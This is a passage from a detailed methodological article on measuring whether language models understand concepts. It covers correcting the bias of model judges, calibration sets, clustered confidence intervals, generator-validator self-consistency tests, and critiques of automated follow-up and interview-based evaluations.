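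Having the judge grade more answers narrows the interval only up to a point. With unlimited follow-up answers but the same calibration set, judge A's interval would still be about ±8 points. With 500 follow-up answers but only 24 calibration answers of each kind, it would be about ±18 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) similarly found that, in its data, 48 calibration answers per condition were too few for a precise corrected result.

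### When people should do all the grading

If people can grade 200 calibration answers, they could instead grade 200 of the follow-up answers and report the result directly. With a true pass rate of 66.7%, the interval would be about ±6.5 points, narrower than judge A's would be even if it graded unlimited answers. In practice, the comparison is slightly worse for the judge, because people would have to grade about 300 answers from this model to find 100 wrong ones.

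Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, with large samples and unlimited answers to grade, the corrected estimate is more precise than human grading alone if

*q*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)² < *θ*(1 − *θ*).

*q* has to be above about 86% when two-thirds of the answers are right, and above about 93% when 90% are right. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

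For a study of 32 concepts with a few hundred free-text answers, human grading is simpler than using a model judge and often better. A model judge becomes more attractive when it is very accurate or when one calibration set can serve many models, although sharing a calibration set carries its own risk.

### Why two models may need two calibration sets

The correction works even if the calibration set and the test have different shares of right answers, so an evaluator can deliberately collect extra wrong answers for calibration. But it assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. If one model writes clearly and another writes confusingly, the judge may recognise the first model's right answers more often.

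Fiedler tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final letter and had to say whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Since the benchmark has an answer key, the true accuracy was known. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points |
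|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's calibration set | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Each corrected with its own calibration set | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |

(The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the differences don't always match exactly.)

Gemma was the better model, but the raw rates were higher for Qwen, and correcting them with a shared calibration set made the error much worse. The corrected estimate had a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points, which excludes zero, so the wrong result looked convincing. With a second judge, correcting with a shared calibration set gave an estimate of −21.8 points.

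The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When two models share a calibration set, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. Here *J* was about 0.38, so the correction multiplied a misleading gap of 12.7 points by about 2.6.

Separate calibration sets removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. For Gemma's answers, *J* was only 0.09, so the judge could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

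Some of these mistakes may reflect the unusual task, in which the judge assessed the reasoning but was scored against a key that shows only whether the final letter was right. If Gemma sometimes reached the right letter by bad reasoning, the judge was right to reject those answers, but Fiedler's method would count the rejections as errors. Whatever the cause, the study shows that an evaluator can't assume a judge treats two models alike.

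A reasonable first check is to estimate *J* separately for each model and compare the values. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration set, but sharing one can still be unsafe when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the difference in *J* could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

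Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts with the human grades for a random sample of one model's answers and uses the judge to adjust them:

estimate = human pass rate + *λ*(judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample).

Suppose people accept 65% of the sample, while the judge accepts 68% of it and 70% of the other answers. The judge's figures suggest that the sample was slightly harder than the rest. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate rises from 65% to 66%. The method chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets almost no weight and the estimate stays close to the human pass rate.

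In mathematics, PPI++ estimated the difference between the models at about −1 point, close to the true +0.3. In biology it correctly favoured Gemma, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The main drawback of PPI++ is that people have to grade a sample of answers from every model. The sample must also be representative, so the evaluator can't add extra wrong answers to it.

A judge's accuracy can also vary by task. It may check rhyme schemes well but recognise paradoxes poorly, and its average accuracy over both would then be wrong for each. It may also grade the keystone poorly, since some models reject most correct definitions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* notes that enlarging the calibration set narrows the interval but doesn't make the set more representative.

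### Follow-up questions on the same concept

All the intervals so far, like the standard errors for the game theory edits, are too narrow if answers about the same concept tend to be right or wrong together. Lee and colleagues' formula doesn't allow for this, and Fiedler lists dependent questions among the cases his analysis leaves out.

The effect can be large. If each concept has *k* follow-up questions, and the judge's verdicts on two questions about the same concept have a correlation of *r*, then *n* answers are only as informative as

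*n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. Suppose the 500 answers in the example cover 25 concepts with 20 questions each, and that *r* = 0.2. They are then worth about 104 independent answers, and judge A's interval widens from ±11 to ±17 points. This assumes that the calibration answers are independent; if they come from a few concepts too, the interval should be wider still.

In practice, evaluators don't need to estimate *r*. They can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole concepts. If the calibration answers cover the same 25 concepts, the steps are:

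1. Draw 25 concepts at random from the 25, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the follow-up and calibration answers for each concept drawn, using them twice if the concept comes up twice.
3. Recalculate *p*, *q*₀, *q*₁ and the corrected rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

An evaluator comparing two models should use the same draw of concepts for both, since some concepts are harder for every model. Lin used a similar method to measure agreement between judges, resampling whole questions because grades for the same question are related. Resampling gives only a rough interval when there are very few concepts, such as the nine from game theory in Mancoridis and colleagues' benchmark.

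### What to report

Fiedler offers a checklist for studies that use model judges. Adapted to follow-up questions and extended to cover clustering and human graders, it comes to this:

- Who or what graded each type of task. For a model judge, give its exact version and the full prompt.
- How many answers the grader couldn't read, and whether they counted as failures.
- The raw failure rate alongside the corrected one, with the name of the correction method.
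- How many right and wrong answers the calibration set contained, which models and tasks they came from, and how often the human graders agreed with one another.
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, for each model separately.
- The number of concepts as well as the number of answers, and whether the confidence interval allows for clustering and for uncertainty about the judge.

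If the judge is poor, or much better at grading one model than another, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

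## Checking whether a model agrees with its own answers

All the graders described so far compare a model's answer with an outside standard, such as an answer key or an expert's opinion. A test that takes less work compares the model's answers with each other. The evaluator asks for an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, then opens a fresh session, shows the model its own example and asks whether it is a slant rhyme. If the model answers no, the two answers contradict each other, and the evaluator can see this without knowing anything about rhyme. The session needs to be fresh because a model that can see it wrote the example may answer yes just to stay consistent.

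Mancoridis and colleagues used this test to separate two explanations for the failures in their benchmark. A model might misunderstand a concept consistently, like a person who both writes and accepts 5-8-5 haikus, in which case the test finds no contradiction. Or it might apply conflicting ideas of the same concept, as GPT-4o seemed to do in the rhyme example.

### Design and scores

The researchers tested the seven models from their benchmark plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. Each of the nine models wrote five examples and five counterexamples of each of the 32 concepts, for a total of 2,880 items, and then judged its own items in separate queries. The incoherence score is the share of items on which the model contradicted itself, doubled so that guessing scores 1.

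| Model | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| o1-mini | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
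| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| All models | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The overall score of 0.22 means that the models contradicted themselves on 11% of the items. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about 60% of those contradictions, and the other seven models had an average score of only 0.11. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest scores, though a model can also score low by being consistently wrong.

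The models chose their own examples, which probably made the test easier. A model can pick cases that are easy to classify, such as a famous haiku as its example and a shopping list as its counterexample. The extra conditions in the benchmark's generation tasks limited such choices.

### A score worse than guessing

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04 on game theory, so it contradicted itself on about 47 of its 90 items. Random guessing would give 45 on average. The standard error is 0.10, so the score is compatible with guessing.

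Claude may have been a very strict or very lenient judge of games rather than guessing. A judge that rejects everything would contradict the model on all 45 examples and agree with it on all 45 counterexamples, for a score of exactly 1, and a judge that accepts everything would get the same score. The published scores combine examples and counterexamples, but reporting the two separately would settle the question.

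Ignorance of game theory alone is unlikely to explain Claude's contradictions, given its results on the benchmark. It misclassified 21% of the games written by PhD students and failed two of the nine generation tasks. If it had made independent errors at those rates here, it would have contradicted itself on about 34% of the items, for a score of 0.68. This estimate is rough, but something about the set-up may have added contradictions.

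Claude may have contradicted itself because its examples lacked context. A best response is a strategy, so if Claude's example was a table of payoffs that didn't say which strategy was the best response, Claude could reasonably reject it later. Alternatively, Claude may sometimes have written an example when asked for a counterexample, or the reverse. A model that always made this mistake but judged its answers perfectly would score 2, the maximum. Reading a dozen of the contradictions would probably show which explanation is right.

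### What a contradiction proves

Suppose that every item has a definite right label. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | The model agrees with itself | The model contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|
| **It wrote what was asked for** | Both answers are right | Only the judgment is wrong |
| **It wrote something else** | Both answers are wrong | Only the written item is wrong |

When a model's two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't show that either answer is right, because two wrong answers can also agree.

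In numbers, let *g* be the share of items that the model wrote wrongly, *c* the share that it judged wrongly, and *b* the share on which it did both. The share of contradictions is

*d* = *g* + *c* − 2*b*.

Since *b* can't be negative, *g* + *c* is at least *d*. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32% of its items, so its two error rates add up to at least 32%, and at least one of them is 16% or more. The same reasoning guarantees very little for Qwen2-VL, which contradicted itself on 6.5%. Its error rates could be low, or they could be high with nearly all the errors overlapping.

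The benchmark results suggest that overlapping errors are a concern. Qwen2-VL and Gemini failed all nine game theory generation tasks, but their incoherence scores in that domain were only 0.06 and 0.16. Claude had the lowest failure rate on those tasks and the highest incoherence. The two sets of results can't be compared directly, because the generation tasks were harder. Still, ranking these models by incoherence would put Claude last in game theory, even though it was the best at writing examples.

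In borderline cases, a model's disagreement with its own answer also doesn't prove that it made an error. Whether two words sound similar enough for a slant rhyme is partly a matter of taste, and a person might change their mind overnight. Having people judge their own examples a day later would help, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this.

### Earlier tests and the always-yes problem

Two studies from 2023 had already compared what models can write with what they can recognise. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models can learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need first. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of these, at least one model wrote better answers than people but was worse at picking the right answer from a list.

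When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a news article, it was right every time if the other options were on unrelated subjects, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate with both kinds of options.

West and colleagues also questioned models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed that people could answer such questions about their own stories almost perfectly, but didn't test this. They did find that people answered questions about the models' texts better than the models that had written them.

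Li, Shrivastava and colleagues directly measured whether models agree with their own answers in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023). They call a model the generator when it answers a question and the validator when it checks the answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15.

The obvious measure is how often the validator accepts the generator's answer. Li and colleagues point out that a validator that always says "correct" would score 100% on it without reading anything. They offer two repairs:

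- Ask the generator for a right answer or a wrong one, at random. The validator should then accept the first kind and reject the second.
- Show the validator two options in random order, only one of which is the generator's preferred answer, and ask it to choose.

With either repair, a validator that always gives the same reply scores about 50%. Mancoridis and colleagues' counterexamples serve the same purpose as the first repair. The first repair works less well if the wrong answers are too easy to spot. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the wrong answer to 89,541 − 9,374 is 98,815, which is larger than 89,541.

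GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time, equivalent to an incoherence score of 0.48. It reached 95.3% on factual questions but only 52.0% on a task where it had to write in a given persona's voice and then identify the persona from the text. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, was slightly more consistent on average, at 79.1%.

### Does training for agreement make models more accurate?

Li and colleagues trained a model called Alpaca-30B on those of its own answers where generator and validator agreed. They repeated this for three rounds without using an answer key. The table gives averages over six tasks, and separate figures for a puzzle called plan arithmetic. In this puzzle, the model has to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 to reach a new total, such as 52. (Changing the 4 to 1 works.)

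| | Consistency | Generator's score | Validator's accuracy | Consistency, plan arithmetic | Generator's accuracy, plan arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 64% | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| Round 1 | 86% | 76% | 87% | 82% | 63% |
| Round 2 | 93% | 77% | 88% | 97% | 63% |
| Round 3 | 94% | 74% | 88% | 97% | 48% |

The first round of training improved every measure, because the model trained on answers on which the generator and validator agreed, and these are more likely to be right. In later rounds, consistency kept rising while accuracy levelled off, and the generator lost most of its gain on plan arithmetic. By round 3, the generator and validator agreed on 97% of the plan arithmetic puzzles, but the model solved fewer than half of them.

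In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that checking only the answer a model is most likely to generate misses much of the disagreement. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, "fruit" is the most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of", but the model answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. It also answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, although it is quite unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal".

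They therefore score every candidate answer twice, by how likely the model is to write it and by how likely the model is to answer yes when asked about it. Both scores are log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability. They measure agreement as the correlation between the two scores across all candidates. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so an evaluator can't always do it with a commercial model.

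Their method, RankAlign, trains the validator to rank answers in the same order as the generator. It raised the correlation by an average of 0.32, but accuracy didn't rise with it. When Gemma-2-2B judged whether one thing is a kind of another, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94 and accuracy changed little. On trivia questions, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the validator accepted only 40% of the right answers, down from 64%. The generator also got much worse at ranking the right answer near the top. These declines were much smaller in Llama models.

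In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train in the opposite direction, from validator to generator. They also correct a flaw in the earlier measure, which is that a low generator score can mean that an answer is rare rather than that the model would reject it. For example, helium and oganesson are both right answers to "What's an example of a noble gas?", so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator should name helium more often.

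Their correction compares how likely the model is to give an answer when asked for a right one (*p*_R) and when asked for a wrong one (*p*_W):

corrected score = log *p*_R − log *p*_W.

Suppose a model names helium 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something that isn't one. For oganesson, the figures are 0.1% and 0.001%. Both are 100 times more likely to be given as right answers than as wrong ones, so they get the same corrected score. A version that needs less compute replaces *p*_W with the answer's probability when the prompt contains no question.

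This time accuracy mostly rose along with agreement. On programming problems, the correlation for Gemma-4-31b rose from 0.22 to 0.76. The chance that a randomly chosen working program outscored a faulty one rose from 73% to 94%, and the validator's accuracy from 71% to 88%. However, the training also used answers labelled right or wrong, and ordinary training on such labels alone raised the chance of a working program outscoring a faulty one from 73% to 85%. For another model, Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary training gave a lower correlation than the new method (0.56 against 0.69) but better ranking of programs (94% against 89%). The researchers tested only how models rank a fixed set of answers, so we don't know whether the method improves the answers a model actually gives.

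### Answers that are logically linked

An evaluator can also look for contradictions between answers to different questions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this approach for questions whose answers nobody knows yet. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament.

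They tested four kinds of link. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. Forecasts of the 100-metre world record can't get slower in later years. Finally, Bayes' rule requires that *P*(*A* | *B*) *P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*) *P*(*A*), because both sides give the probability that *A* and *B* both happen. The table shows how often the models broke each rule badly:

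| | Negation | Rewording | Change over time | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |

The last column looks worse partly because of how Fluri and colleagues measured it. For negation, a violation counts as bad if the sum differs from 1 by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts. They also asked the same question four times in identical words, and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the bad violations that appeared when questions were reworded.

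Fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't necessarily fix the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its bad violations on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks and scored violations by the profit that a gambler could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is guaranteed. (The actual score uses a more complicated betting scheme.)

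Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had since been resolved. Forecasters that handled conditional probabilities consistently were usually more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. The negation check was much less informative, since the more consistent forecasters were more accurate on one set (0.60) but somewhat less accurate on the other (−0.36). These correlations come from a small group of forecasters, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to pass a check, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

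A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks, just as a validator that always answers yes passes the naive test of self-agreement. Tests of concepts have the same problem. If both players in a game have a strictly dominant strategy, one that is always better than the alternatives, the game must have a pure Nash equilibrium. An evaluator can ask a model about each property separately and count a yes followed by a no as an inconsistency, but a model that always answers yes would pass. Asking whether the game lacks a pure Nash equilibrium would detect such a model, because a consistent model that answered yes to the first question would have to answer no to this one.

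## Letting one model write, answer and grade the follow-up questions

In the incoherence test, people still choose the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues also propose a procedure in which a model writes the follow-up questions, answers them and grades its own answers, so the evaluator only has to supply a benchmark with an answer key. This takes little effort and works for almost any subject. The researchers describe the result as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, but it can easily be higher than the true rate.

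### The procedure

1. Give the model a question from MMLU and check its answer against the key. Continue only if the answer is right.
2. Ask the model to write five other questions that depend on the same concept.
3. Ask it to answer each of them.
4. Ask it to produce a subtly wrong version of each answer.
5. In separate prompts, ask it to grade the original answers and the spoiled ones. It should call the originals correct and the spoiled ones incorrect.
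6. Find the share of verdicts that differ from these expectations, and multiply it by 2 so that guessing scores 1.

Each starting question therefore leads to ten verdicts.

The prompts' wording affects what the verdicts mean. When answering a question, the model must give its single best answer, explaining it only if the question calls for that. Under the spoiling prompt, it must introduce a subtle error that a person who knows the concept would still recognise, but it may leave an already wrong answer unchanged. Under the grading prompt, it may accept an answer only if the answer, including its reasoning, is "completely correct".

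Like the counterexamples in the incoherence test, the spoiled answers are there to catch a judge that approves of everything.

A right answer to one MMLU question is weak evidence of understanding. A model guessing at random will be right a quarter of the time, and a model that isn't guessing may have seen the question before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classes 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, and reports that six models lost an average of 7.0 percentage points when the surface form of the questions changed.

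Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Claude Sonnet 4, which isn't among the nine models in their results. Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which you meet someone at a family reunion, and their father's grandfather was the brother of your mother's grandfather. It answered "third cousins", but rejected that answer when asked to grade it.

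The answer was right. The two brothers are great-grandfathers of the two people at the reunion, so the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both, which makes the two people third cousins. Claude contradicted itself, but its mistake was in the grading, so an evaluator who looked only at its answers would have found nothing wrong.

### Results

| Model | Rescaled rate (standard error) | Unexpected verdicts |
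|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.36 (0.02) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 (0.02) | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 (0.06) | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50 (0.02) | 25% |
| o1-mini | 0.66 (0.02) | 33% |
| o3-mini | 0.66 (0.04) | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.82 (0.02) | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.82 (0.00) | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.86 (0.02) | 43% |
| Overall | 0.62 (0.01) | 31% |

The overall rate of 0.62 means that 31% of the verdicts were unexpected. It doesn't mean that the models got either 62% or 31% of the questions wrong.

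Some of the standard errors are puzzling. If the verdicts were independent, GPT-4o's standard error would imply about 200 verdicts, from 20 starting questions, and Llama's would imply about 2,400. Qwen2-VL has the same rate as Llama, but its standard error rounds to 0.00, which would require more than 38,000 verdicts. Either the sample sizes differed enormously or at least one of the standard errors is wrong.

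The ranking also differs sharply from the one in the incoherence test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often in that test but have two of the three lowest rates here, while o3-mini went from the lowest score to one of the higher ones. Across the nine models, the two measures correlate at −0.52. With so few models that could be chance, but two good measures of the same weakness should have a clearly positive correlation.

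*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* asks why reasoning models in particular would be so coherent on one test and do so poorly on the other. One possible explanation is that the automatic procedure has more steps. A model can score badly on it by writing unclear questions, planting errors too subtle to notice or grading too strictly. None of these problems arises when it judges a short example of a slant rhyme. Each model also wrote its own questions, so a model that set itself harder ones would look worse. The published rates don't separate these causes.

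### The lower-bound argument

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the true rate of misunderstanding should be at least as high as the measured one. In their argument, every answer the judge rejects reveals a misunderstanding. A rejected answer is either wrong, in which case the model misunderstood the concept when it answered, or right, in which case it misunderstood the concept when it graded, as in the cousins example. The procedure also misses some misunderstandings, because the judge may accept a wrong answer.

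This works only if every unexpected verdict reveals a misunderstanding, and there are several ordinary reasons why one might not.

The question may be ambiguous. Suppose the model asks what Anna should call her cousin's daughter. A genealogist would say "first cousin once removed", but many people would say "second cousin". If the model answers in everyday language and then grades by the genealogist's rules, it has used the term inconsistently but may still understand the family relationship.

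The error a model plants may not be a real one, a problem Ejaz and colleagues had with some of their shortened definitions. A model that tries to be subtle can easily make a change that doesn't matter. The judge then correctly accepts the answer, but the procedure counts this as a failure. The model may have failed to plant a real error because it doesn't understand the concept, or because it followed the instruction badly.

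A strict judge may reject a correct but brief answer for leaving out a step, because the answering prompt requires an explanation only if the question does, while the grading prompt requires completely correct reasoning. Competent graders often disagree about partly correct answers. In *MemSIF* (2026), GPT-4o disagreed with the human verdict on 31 of 440 answers, most often because an answer was partly correct or expressed the right idea indirectly. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, counts partly correct answers as incorrect, but its experts still disagreed on 84 of 925 answers, about 9%, and a third expert had to decide.

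If 9% of a model's verdicts were unexpected for reasons like these, its rescaled rate would be 0.18 even with no misunderstanding. That is half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate but about a fifth of Gemini's, so borderline answers alone are unlikely to explain the highest rates.

Finally, the mistake may be a slip, such as miscopying a number in a chemistry problem, rather than a misunderstanding of the chemistry. Running the answering and grading steps several times would help to distinguish the two, because a misunderstanding should recur more consistently than a slip.

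### A worked example

Even if the questions are clear and all the planted errors are real, the rescaled rate can be much higher than the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 follow-up questions and gets 80 right. It then grades those answers and another 100 with planted errors, all of which are wrong. It accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones.

| | Number | Accepted | Rejected | Unexpected verdicts |
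|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right original answers | 80 | 72 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong original answers | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Spoiled answers | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

The judge rejects 20 originals and accepts 40 spoiled answers, so 60 of the 200 verdicts (30%) are unexpected. Doubling that gives a rescaled rate of 0.60, but the model answers only 20% of the questions incorrectly. Most of the unexpected verdicts occur because the model fails to notice planted errors.

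The same calculation works for any model and judge. Let *θ* be the share of original answers that are right, and let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge rejects a share *θ*(1 − *q*₁) + (1 − *θ*)*q*₀ of the originals and accepts a share 1 − *q*₀ of the spoiled answers. There are equally many of each, so doubling the overall share of unexpected verdicts is the same as adding these two shares:

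*R* = *θ*(1 − *q*₁) + (1 − *θ*)*q*₀ + (1 − *q*₀) = 1 − *θ*(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = 1 − *θJ*,

where *J* is Youden's *J* from the correction formula. In the example, *J* = 0.5 and *R* = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The rescaled rate equals the share of wrong answers when the judge is perfect (*J* = 1) and is higher when the judge is any worse. Under these assumptions, the procedure gives an upper bound on that share, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument above.

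The formula assumes that the judge is as good at spotting the model's own errors as at spotting planted ones. If the judge accepted all the original answers and rejected all the spoiled ones, the rate would be 0 even with 20% of the original answers wrong. This is the kind of undercounting that Mancoridis and colleagues had in mind. It can't happen if the model leaves its wrong answers unchanged in the spoiling step and grades them consistently. The judge then grades the same wrong answer twice, and the expected verdict is "correct" once and "incorrect" once. Since the judge gives the same verdict both times, one of the two doesn't match the expected verdict.

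The procedure could be read more generously as measuring how often a model shows a misunderstanding at any stage, in answering or grading. The rescaled rate isn't a lower bound on that either. In the example, 20 questions have wrong answers. Among the other 80, the judge wrongly rejects 8 original answers and wrongly accepts 32 spoiled ones. If these mistakes all concern different questions, 60 questions are affected. If they overlap as often as chance would predict, about 57 are affected, fewer than the 60 implied by the rescaled rate.

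The figure before doubling, 0.31 for the nine models overall, is a safer lower bound than 0.62. Each question has only two verdicts, so 60 unexpected verdicts must involve at least 30 questions. If every unexpected verdict revealed a misunderstanding, 0.31 would therefore be a valid lower bound, but 0.62 would not.

The formula also helps interpret the highest rates. Gemini's 0.86 means *θJ* = 0.14. If Gemini had been a perfect judge, only 14% of its answers would have been right, which is hard to believe for questions it wrote itself on concepts it had just been tested on. If 80% of its answers were right, *J* would be about 0.18, and it could barely have told right answers from spoiled ones. Poor grading or harmless planted errors probably explain much more of its rate than wrong answers do.

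### Repairing the procedure

The simplest repair is to report the results for original and spoiled answers separately. A judge that always says "correct" accepts all 100 originals and all 100 spoiled answers. Half of its verdicts are then unexpected and the rescaled rate is 1, even if the model answered every question perfectly. Other bad judges get the same score:

| Judge | Originals rejected | Spoiled answers accepted | Rescaled rate |
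|---|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 20% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Always says "correct" | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always says "incorrect" | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Separate figures identify these judges immediately, but they don't show how many answers were wrong. In the example, the judge accepted 80% of the originals and rejected 60% of the spoiled answers. If it never rejected a right answer, the correction formula for model judges would put the share of originals that were right at 67%. If it rejected a fifth of the right answers, the formula would put that share at 100%. To narrow this range, someone has to find out which answers are right.

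People should therefore check a sample of items to confirm that the question is clear and depends on the intended concept, that the original answer is right, and that the spoiled answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of the 100 planted errors in the example were harmless, meaning the spoiled answers were still right. The judge would accept 18 of those answers and 32 of the other 80, and the rescaled rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 even though the model's answers and grading were no worse. A sample of 100 planted errors is enough for a rough estimate. If 10 of them turn out to be harmless, the true share is probably between 5% and 18%.

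A second judge, preferably a different model, can grade the same answers. In the cousins example, a judge that worked through the family tree would have accepted "third cousins", exposing Claude's grading error. A person can then read only the answers on which the judges disagree, which takes much less time than reading them all. But both judges can make the same mistake, so a person also needs to check some of the answers on which they agree.

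*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in models that carry out long tasks, uses both kinds of check. At least two people graded each of 300 answers, with a third settling disagreements, and the model judge's verdicts were right 92.67% of the time. Four other model judges then graded the same answers. Of these, GPT-5.4 agreed most often with the main judge, on 92.8% of the answers. For the automatic procedure, people would also have to check the questions and the planted errors, because the model produces those too.

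### Interviewing a model

Other researchers have built systems in which one model interviews another. The interviewer starts from a benchmark question and bases its follow-up questions on the other model's answers. This removes the most obvious weakness of the automatic procedure, which is that the same model writes, answers and grades the follow-up questions.

*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early example, has separate roles for asking questions and grading the replies, although GPT-4 filled both in the main experiments. Because the roles are separate, another judge can later grade the same conversation. Each conversation started from a benchmark question that the grader could answer itself and lasted up to five rounds. The grader scored every reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness.

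To see whether the interviews could detect memorised answers, Yu and colleagues deliberately trained versions of the small model Llama 2 7B on the test questions of ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark:

| Training | Benchmark accuracy | Interview score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Test questions added during fine-tuning | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Test questions added during pre-training | 76.8% | 51.2 |

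The models that had seen the test did much better on the benchmark and worse in the interview. This is good evidence that interviews can expose a score that rests on memorisation. It's less clear that weak knowledge of science lowered their interview scores, since they also tended to wander off topic and repeat themselves. The extra training may have made them worse at conversation in general.

Yu and colleagues also had three experts rate replies from 100 conversations. The grader's overall scores correlated at 0.81 with the experts' average.

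The best-documented system is *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024). The interviewer, GPT-4o by default, first alters a benchmark question so that a memorised answer is less useful. If the model being tested answers wrongly, the interviewer gives feedback without revealing the answer and lets it try again. The interviewer then asks a follow-up question, such as how the model worked out a particular quantity or what it can add to its explanation.

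Unlike Mancoridis and colleagues, Kim and colleagues asked follow-up questions after wrong first answers as well as right ones. This makes it possible to check whether a right first answer predicts success later. The table gives the share of follow-up questions that each model answered correctly on competition mathematics problems (MATH) and on a second set of reasoning problems (MINT):

| Model | MATH, after a right answer | MATH, after a wrong answer | MINT, after a right answer | MINT, after a wrong answer |
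|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 17% | 96% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 56% | 85% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 22% | 91% | 74% |
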